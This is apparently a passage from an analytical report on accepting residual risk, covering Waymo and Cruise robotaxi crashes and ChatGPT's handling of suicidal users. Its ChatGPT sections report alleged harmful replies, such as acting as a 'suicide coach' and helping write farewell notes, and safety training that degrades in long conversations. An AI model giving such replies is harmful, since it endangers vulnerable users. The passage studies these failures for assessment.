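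The national average is a doubtful standard for city taxis. It includes freeways, and Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues report that other roads had 2.7 times the death rate of freeways in 2023. It also includes rural roads, which tend to be deadlier than urban ones. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* that the median rate of fatal crashes in the 50 largest US urban areas was below the national average, and that the rate in Memphis was 7.5 times the rate in Boston. If the human death rate on Waymo's streets were 1.5 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have only a 2% chance of covering 271.3 million miles without a death. If it were 0.6, they would have a 20% chance, and a record without deaths would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers.

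Deaths may not fall as much as injuries do, because fatal crashes are a different mix. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found that more of them involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or vehicles travelling in opposite directions, and warned that a good record in minor crashes may not predict the record in severe ones. Waymo's results for these types of crash are uneven. Its cars had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. But they had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag fired, against 13 expected, and that difference could be due to chance.

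Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But the simulations can't reveal new kinds of fatal crashes that the software might cause, because the researchers only included crashes that human drivers had already had.

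### Deaths that involve a Waymo and deaths that it causes

People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other vehicles died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and another car then hit and killed him. The Waymo in San Francisco plainly did nothing to cause the death there. The Waymo in Tempe had to stop for the pedestrian, unlike a car that causes a rear-end collision by braking suddenly for no reason.

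Counting or excluding such deaths makes a large difference when there are so few. The table extends the rule of three to fleets that have had one or two fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes counted in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to show a rate below 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 250 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 525 million |

After a single death, the fleet would have to drive about 145 million more miles without another before Waymo could make the same claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) treats this problem with a method that also accounts for how confident people were, before any driving, that the engineers had met their target. As the claimed rate gets closer to that target, the total mileage needed to support the claim grows without limit, but the extra mileage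 needed after one death does not.

The human rate of 1.20 includes every road death, and many of the drivers involved were as blameless as the stationary Waymo. A comparison that counts only the deaths a Waymo caused therefore has to remove blameless crashes from the human record too. If that halved the human rate, to 0.6, zero deaths would again be weak evidence. A comparison that counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo should use the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes, which is higher than the number of crashes because many involve two or more vehicles.

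Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which is the better choice for a company judging its own product. But it excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If one of its cars made a cyclist swerve into the path of a truck and the cyclist died, the comparison would not include the death, although Waymo would have to report it to the federal government. The figures also cover only five areas, so they would not include a death in a newer market such as Dallas or the miles driven there.

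### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during student drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The reported injuries were minor.

Waymo judged its car's response by comparing it with a computer model of a human driver. The modeled driver is sober and always watching the developing danger, which is a higher standard than the average motorist meets. Waymo said that such a driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, that impact would have had more than five times as much energy as the actual one.

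That is a point in the car's favour, but the comparison gives the model driver the same approach speed of 17 mph. The formula for braking distance shows how much this matters:

d = (u² − v²) / 2a

Here u is the speed when braking starts, v is the speed at impact and a is the deceleration. With constant braking at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres, so the model driver must have started braking roughly a quarter of a second later than the car. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked from the same point, it would have stopped in 2.9 metres, just short of the child. The model driver would have stopped in time from about 11 mph. These figures are rough because real brakes take a moment to reach full force, but they suggest that driving slightly slower could have prevented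 the collision.

The dispute is therefore about how fast a careful driver would have approached a school at drop-off time with a double-parked car blocking the view. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the Waymo had been cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

In describing Waymo's framework, Favarò and colleagues separate collision avoidance, which means responding well once a danger has arisen, from conflict avoidance, which means not getting into the danger. They say the tests against the model driver cover collision avoidance, and only when another road user starts the conflict. They also mention a policy of limiting speed where something blocks the view as an example of a safety measure. The comparison with the model driver therefore covers braking, while approach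 speed is left to other parts of the safety case, where outsiders cannot see the criteria.

### Whether a good average excuses careless driving

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, argues that a lower crash rate is not enough to make a driverless car acceptably safe. A person who has driven for thirty years without an accident and then runs a red light is still responsible for the people they hit, and no court would excuse the injury because of their earlier good driving. Koopman thinks that a computer driver should have the same duty of care on every trip, however many lives the fleet saves overall.

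He also objects to averages that hide a transfer of risk. If driverless cars saved ten passengers but killed five more pedestrians, total deaths would fall, but people who never chose to ride in one would be worse off. A maker could claim a safety benefit only by ignoring the harm to those pedestrians.

Waymo's figures are strong evidence against such a transfer to pedestrians as a whole. Injury crashes are down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But the pedestrian total can hide a higher risk to a smaller group, as the average risk of natalizumab hid the higher risk to patients with JC virus antibodies. Suppose human drivers would have injured two children near schools over the same distance, and four of Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes injured children there. Injuries to those children would have doubled without changing the 93% reduction. Four or more such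 crashes where two were expected would happen by chance about one time in seven, so the count alone could not show whether Waymo's cars put those children at greater risk, and investigators would have to examine how the cars drove.

A second reply is that demanding faultless driving could lead to more deaths. Waymo cites modelling by RAND, a US research organisation, in which introducing self-driving cars early, when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, prevented more harm than waiting until they were nearly perfect. If regulators had taken every Waymo off the road after the collision in Santa Monica, and passengers had gone back to human drivers, more people would probably have been hurt. This is a good argument against grounding the fleet, but Waymo could investigate the crash and change how its cars approach schools while the service continued.

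Koopman's point about careless driving is in one way stronger for software than for people. When a motorist drives too fast past a school, it is one person's lapse on one occasion. If a Waymo does so because of how its software chooses a speed, every car with the same software may do it at every school. The injury in Santa Monica was minor and barely affects the fleet's injury rate, but it could still show that a claim about the car's behaviour near children is false. Decisions about whether the software needs to change should therefore rest on the single event, even though the fleet's record is the right evidence for deciding whether the service should continue.

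### Who accepts a death

At a technology conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot. "I think that society will," she replied. She said the company expects such a death to happen eventually and plans for it. She added that society should hold companies to a high standard of safety.

Her answer was candid, and arithmetic supports the expectation behind it. Even if Waymo's cars caused only one death per billion miles, less than a tenth of the US rate for all road deaths, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would cause a death every five years on average.

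Predicting that the public will accept a death is different from a decision to accept the risk. Natalizumab patients in the United States sign a form about the drug's risk, but pedestrians in Phoenix sign no such form about Waymo's cars. In 2021 Waymo proposed to the US government that regulation begin with makers of driverless cars certifying their own safety cases. The company would then decide which risks are reasonable, using criteria that people on the street cannot read. If Waymo published its limits for deaths and serious injuries before its software caused a death, outsiders could at least check whether the harm was within those limits.

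## Cruise and the recall after a rare crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had driven more than five million miles when one of its driverless taxis struck a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and then dragged her. Cruise's executives at first kept the fleet on the road because they considered its overall record good. A month later the company recalled the software in all its driverless cars, even though it estimated that a similar crash would happen only once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

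### A person thrown into the lane

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of Exponent's review with California's utilities commission, along with an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, but some of its findings are unfavourable to the company.

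The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the road on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's lane, and then fled.

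The robotaxi's software had correctly tracked the woman as a pedestrian for more than half a minute. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predictions for her path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would cross the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi braked a quarter of a second before it hit her, because the software detected an unidentified object ahead, and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

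Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The robotaxi reached her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. At night, drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard, and braking to a stop would have taken just over one second more.

A computer can react faster than that. By Exponent's calculation, the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane about 21 feet ahead. To brake by then, it would have had to react instantly to her landing, but it would have had about 2.1 seconds if it had responded to the Nissan's impact. So it is hard to see why Exponent also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to that impact.

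Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, also criticises the robotaxi's earlier driving. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must exercise due care and slow down where necessary.

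A developer can reasonably accept some risk of hitting people who land in front of a car, because no car can stop instantly. But the developer should put the limits of that risk in writing before a crash and base them on what the car can physically do. Cruise employees instead called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" afterwards, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Koopman quotes. The first impact fits within such limits only partly, because one of its causes was software that did not account for a collision in the next lane.

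### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed as a risk control. A car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor collision can block the road and may cause another crash, so in many cases the software moved it out of the way. After more dangerous collisions it was supposed to stay where it was. Exponent traced the wrong choice through these steps:

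1. To work out where the impact had occurred, the software used the position at which it had last tracked the object. The woman was so low and close that the relevant laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.
2. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. That led to a pullover instead of an emergency stop.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position and drove on.
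4. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. It never detected that someone was trapped.

Without the wheel problem, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software misjudged the pedestrian's position. Better recognition of pedestrians would not by itself have prevented the dragging, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a safety argument based only on broken components would have identified no problem.

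Physical limits partly excuse the first impact but not the dragging, because the car had stopped and only had to stay still. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened. An accepted risk of hitting someone who lands in the lane does not cover the dragging, because that further harm had a different cause, the measure meant to make collisions less dangerous.

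Koopman argues that a car should wait for a remote operator before moving after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. A waiting car can block the street, and Koopman suggests that the heavy criticism Cruise had faced for stranded cars may have influenced the design. A delay of a few seconds still seems minor when the software has just detected a collision with what may be a person.

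### Once in 10 million to 100 million miles

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Like the FAA with the 737 MAX, the two executives let the fleet keep operating while engineers studied the problem. But a good overall record could not show that the cars would respond safely after hitting someone, because they had almost never been in that situation.

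Cruise then spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out when the car might wrongly pull over. Based on this work, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. The company reached this estimate on 26 October and paused all driverless operations that day. It cited the estimate, California's suspension of its permits two days earlier and the need to improve public trust. The report does not explain why the range is so wide.

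The table compares the two ends of the range with Cruise's record and with human drivers. The human rate, about one crash with a serious injury or death per 4.7 million miles, comes from the benchmark in Waymo's comparison.

| | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes expected in 5 million miles | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one in 5 million miles | 39% | 5% |
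| Rate as a share of the human rate for all serious crashes | 47% | 5% |
| Crashes per year in a fleet driving 200 million miles a year | 20 | 2 |

One such crash in five million miles is about six times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Cruise's record is therefore evidence for the higher end of its range, though a single crash is not enough to be sure.

The human comparison is rough because Waymo's benchmark covers several cities, and a collision with "a risk of serious injury" does not always cause serious injury. It also compares a single fault with every kind of serious crash that human drivers have. If the fault caused such a collision once in 10 million miles, its rate alone would be nearly half the human rate. At once in 100 million miles, the fleet could easily remain safer than human drivers overall. That would be a good reason to continue the service, but the fault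 should still be fixed.

The delay before the pause also carried some risk. If the fleet drove half a million miles in those three weeks, Cruise's estimate implies a 0.5% to 5% chance of another such crash.

### When a rare failure is a safety defect

Under the US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a maker must recall a vehicle if it has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicle drives no worse than the average human. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2016) explained how it applies this test to automated vehicles in guidance that is not legally binding.

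If nobody knows why a part fails, NHTSA looks for a "significant number of failures" in normal use. The number must be more than trivial but can be a small share of the parts sold. The agency considers how often comparable parts fail, how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part and how severe the harm is. If engineers know the cause of a hazard, NHTSA does not need a record of failures, so software with a known dangerous flaw is defective even if it has never failed on the road.

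A defect normally poses an unreasonable risk only if it is likely to lead to a "non-negligible" number of future crashes, injuries or deaths, but the threshold is much lower for grave hazards. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries from General Motors carburettors that could set engines on fire would be too many. The court relied on its ruling that year about steering parts that broke and left drivers without control. General Motors lost the steering case even though it had offered a forecast of future injuries. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a federal trial court summarised the rule as a presumption that any defect involving a loss of control poses an unreasonable risk.

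By these standards Cruise's software very probably had a safety defect. Its engineers knew the cause, the possible harm was grave, and the company expected the problem to recur once in 100 million miles. Under the carburettor ruling, that estimate amounts to an admission that injuries will occur. Cruise called the recall voluntary and said that it acted "in an abundance of caution". That understates its legal duty, since manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA once they know of them. However, the older cases concerned mechanical parts, so a court might not have applied them to driving software in the same way.

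NHTSA does not list the cost of a repair among the factors for deciding whether a flaw is a safety defect. In practice, though, a cheap remedy leaves a company with little reason to argue about the rate. Cruise's remedy was a software update, and Cruise or General Motors owned every car, so there were no customers to notify. Cruise had already recalled software on 300 vehicles that April, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023).

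Safety engineers do consider cost. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) applies much the same test as ALARP to autonomous systems. By that test, Cruise should have fixed the software even if its most optimistic estimate was right.

The arguments against a recall are reasons to test an update carefully, but they are weak reasons to keep software that engineers know can drive on with a person underneath. A company that recalled its software for every imaginable failure might never finish, and NHTSA accepts that manufacturers need not build vehicles that "never fail". Each change can also create a new problem. Cruise reported that the updated car would have stayed still on 2 October, but it did not say how often the new version would stay stopped in a traffic lane when pulling over would be safer.

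The recall's software update dealt only with what the car did after a collision. NHTSA separately investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. That question is relevant to the first impact.

### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff did not mention the dragging in meetings with regulators that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed it and waited for questions, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. City police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA,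 and its press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a fixation on correcting news stories that had left out the Nissan. The firm interviewed Cruise's employees and contractors but not the regulators, whose account is less favourable to Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency.

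The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for suspending the commercial service. The cars' performance showed they were not safe for public use, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Either ground allows a suspension under the state's rules. The incomplete disclosure was therefore only part of the official reason, although Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

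The two grounds also call for different remedies, because a complete account on 3 October would not have made the software safer, and the software update did not make Cruise's reports more reliable. The omissions matter most for evidence that only the company can supply, such as its estimate of one crash in 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise derived that estimate from its own driving data and simulations, so a regulator that doubted the company's candour had good reason to ask for the underlying work.

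## What ChatGPT's published figures can show about a suicide

Cruise estimated how often the fault in its cars would put someone at risk of serious injury. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has published how many users show signs of suicidal intent and how well its models respond in tests, but not how often a response contributes to a death. Families of users who died by suicide have sued the company. Such a death could count as an expected harm only if OpenAI had documented the kind of harm, its severity and its frequency beforehand.

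### The figures of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people. It also estimates that about 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

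The estimates depend on an imperfect detection system. In a footnote, OpenAI compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the system flagged 1,500 of every million users, but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of those it should not flag, about 1,000 of the 1,500 flags would be false. That would leave about 500 correct flags, or 0.05% of users. OpenAI doesn't publish the error rates needed to tell how much this affects its estimates.

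The company also tested how its models respond. The table compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The middle two rows come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and use a narrower standard, based only on whether the model produced content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

| Measure for suicide and self-harm | August version | October version |
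|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour in more than 1,000 hard test conversations | 77% | 91% |
| No forbidden content, tests about intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| No forbidden content, tests about instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Responses in real use that fell short | no figure published | about 65% fewer |

Software graded these tests. Clinicians separately reviewed responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. But across suicide, other mental health problems and emotional reliance on the chatbot, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time.

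A simple model shows how much disagreement this is. Suppose every response has a right verdict, each clinician reaches it with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

For agreement of 71–77%, each clinician's chance of grading a response correctly (q) must be between about 0.82 and 0.87, so each would be wrong about 13–18% of the time. That is higher than GPT-5's 9% failure rate in test conversations, though the comparison is loose because the clinicians and the software graded different sets of responses. Still, an accepted failure rate needs a definition of failure that qualified people can apply consistently, and these clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the responses.

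### Why the 9% gives no number of failures

The 9% error rate cannot be multiplied by 1.2 million people to estimate how many suicidal users ChatGPT fails every week, because OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. The system card says that the company built its tests around cases its models were still getting wrong, and OpenAI states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The tests can show whether a new model handles such cases better, but not how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

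The failure rate in real use depends on how many real conversations are as hard as the tests:

f = h × f₁ + (1 − h) × f₂

Here f is the overall failure rate, h is the share of hard conversations, f₁ is the failure rate in those and f₂ is the failure rate in the rest. Suppose f₁ is 9%, as in the test, and f₂ is 0.1%. The overall rate is then 0.28% if 2% of real conversations are hard, and 4.6% if half are. With one conversation per person, these rates mean about 3,300 and 55,000 failures a week, and the published figures are compatible with both.

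The two numbers also measure different things, since the 0.15% is a share of people, who may each have many conversations, and the 91% is a share of test conversations. A response that falls short of the desired behaviour may only omit a crisis line number, or it may give dangerous information. Very few such failures may lead to a death, but the test score doesn't measure how many do.

The figure from real use is a 65% reduction without the absolute rates, so it could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. The test scores show a similar relative improvement, with failures falling 61%, from 23% to 9%. That is good evidence that the October version was better, but a relative reduction cannot be compared with a number of harms. OpenAI must have some estimate of both absolute rates, because it could not have calculated the reduction without them.

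### Deaths that would happen without a chatbot

The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a population of 800 million would have roughly 70,000 suicides a year, or more than 1,300 a week, even without chatbots. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, nationality and other ways, so their base rate could be considerably higher or lower. Even at a tenth of the world rate, there would be about 7,000 suicides a year.

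Some ChatGPT users will therefore certainly die by suicide, many of them shortly after using it. Among hundreds of millions of people, suicides would be expected whether the chatbot was dangerous, harmless or helpful. This makes a user's suicide very different evidence from a case of PML, the brain infection that MS patients almost never develop without natalizumab.

The base rate does not show what effect the chatbot had. The number of suicides among users in a year is

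D = B + A − P

where B is the number that would have happened without the chatbot, A is the number it added and P is the number it prevented. If B is 70,000, a chatbot that added 500 deaths and prevented 2,000 would leave 68,500. One that added 2,000 and prevented 500 would leave 71,500. These totals differ by only about 4%, while the uncertainty about B is far larger, so even an accurate count of deaths could not distinguish a chatbot that saves 1,500 lives a year from one that costs 1,500. A chatbot could also change when or how someone dies without changing the year's total.

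Residual risk here concerns A, the added deaths. A company that wrote "about 70,000 of our users will die by suicide each year" in its safety argument would have documented the base rate, not the harm from its product. If it therefore treated every suicide as expected, no number of deaths that the chatbot had helped to cause would count against the argument. Even if P were much larger than A, the company would still have to ask whether it could have prevented the added deaths at reasonable cost.

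The base rate matters less once investigators have read the conversations, because they learn more from what ChatGPT wrote than from the fact that a user died. If a safety argument claims that ChatGPT does not encourage suicide, a transcript in which it does so contradicts the claim, even if the person survives. A death is much weaker evidence against the argument if the transcript shows only supportive replies.

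### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegations that ChatGPT acted as a suicide coach and systematically isolated their son from the people he loved. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports the lawsuit's claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as Adam did. The Decoder reported that the family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

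In its court response on 25 November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. OpenAI also said the complaint quotes only selected parts of the conversations. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account.

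His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation because they make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT. They are a weaker defence of the safety argument. OpenAI trains its models to suggest crisis lines to people with such thoughts, so a safeguard that works only for people at low risk fails at its main purpose.

The 100 referrals are also less reassuring than they sound. They show that one risk control worked many times, but someone who has a very long exchange with a chatbot gives it many chances to fail. If each reply meets the required standard with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n replies is

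1 − sⁿ

| Share of replies that meet the standard | 10 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that responds well 99% of the time would therefore probably fail at least once in 100 replies. An average over all users does not show this, as was also true for natalizumab. Most of these failures might do no harm, but the people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide the longest face the most failures.

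The case is still in the California courts. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that lawyers for the plaintiffs told the court in July that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December there were 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict liability for defects, or a service, as the company argues. The Raines' case does not appear to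 have a trial date yet.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths in which ChatGPT played a part. The claims in a suit are unproven until a court has examined them, and some of these suits concern other kinds of harm. But relatives can sue only if they find the conversations. The Lebanese family waited three months for information while investigators examined their son's devices.

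### A weakness disclosed afterwards

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued the company. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

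OpenAI's acknowledgement is compatible with both sides' accounts of Adam Raine's conversations. ChatGPT could have referred him to help more than 100 times and still have given harmful answers. The acknowledgement does not prove that it gave such answers, because OpenAI was describing a general weakness, but it does mean that the number of referrals cannot show whether it did.

The disclosure came months after he died, so it cannot show that anyone had accepted the risk beforehand. OpenAI could not have accepted the risk if it did not know of the weakness when he was using ChatGPT. If it did know, somebody inside the company may have judged the risk tolerable, but he and his parents had no public warning that the safeguards might weaken. Such an internal judgement carries little authority, as with the FAA's unpublished calculation for the 737 MAX.

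When a company learned of a risk also matters in court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned partly that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

Deaths after August 2025 are harder to classify, because by then OpenAI had publicly described the weakness. Mathias Habib, the Lebanese family's son, was 15 when he died in April 2026. His father's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT kept talking with him after he expressed suicidal thoughts. If so, this may be the failure that OpenAI had described eight months earlier. His death would still not be an expected harm, because OpenAI had not said how often the failure occurs or how often it contributes to a death, and no regulator or other outside body had judged the risk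 tolerable.

PML became an expected harm of natalizumab through labelling, public debate and written consent. OpenAI's blog post involved none of these. By the logic of ALARP, announcing a weakness strengthens the company's duty to fix it, because the company can no longer say that it overlooked the problem.

### Risk that builds up over time

In its first figures after the disclosure, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced that the company had also trained ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. For example, a question that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous if the user spoke of wanting to die an hour before.

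Warning signs can also be spread over separate conversations, so OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In internal tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. The announcement gives no starting rates. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most 67% before the change, because it cannot exceed 100%. By the same reasoning, the starting share for the 39% improvement was at most 72%.

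The model failed in at least a third of the long test conversations, although seven months earlier OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. Both figures can be correct, since the tests used different conversations and probably different models. They show how much a score depends on which hard cases the testers choose, and neither measures how often the model fails real users.

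Transluce, a research organisation, published a much larger independent test in August 2026. It generated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models released since May 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulations more realistic by supplying anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Automated judges graded 14 kinds of behaviour that more than 30 clinical experts helped define.

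The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older models did. The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped write farewell notes. A test of direct questions about suicide could easily miss these weaknesses.

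Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the developer interface, because OpenAI no longer offers the model in ChatGPT. The version consumers used may have behaved differently. A bad result for GPT-4o today would therefore not prove how it behaved when Adam Raine used it, and a good result for a 2026 model is weak evidence of that behavior.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Before the newer models appeared, a RAND study published on the day of the Raines' lawsuit found that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were inconsistent in answering less extreme questions about suicide that could still harm people, according to Fortune (2025). *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October 2026, describes new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

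*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, measures that pattern. It tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians wrote the user's part. For each conversation, clinicians also revised a checklist of what a good reply should contain and weighted each item by importance. Three AI models then voted on whether a reply satisfied each item.

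| Share of weighted checklist items satisfied | Median model | Best model on that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving useful resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalating | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| All items | 71.4% | 88.4% |

Replies prepared by clinicians satisfied 98.7% of the items. When a model fully recognised the crisis, it still omitted at least one recommended resource or safety step 35.3% of the time. In most of those cases it offered some other route to human help, but in 18% of them the final reply offered none. Those cases make up about 6% (18% of 35.3%) of all conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis.

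A company that tested only for forbidden content would miss most of these failures, because a reply can be kind and contain nothing dangerous but still not give a suicidal person anyone to call. Rein and colleagues also warn that a poorly handled refusal can discourage people from seeking help, so a chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would not necessarily be safer.

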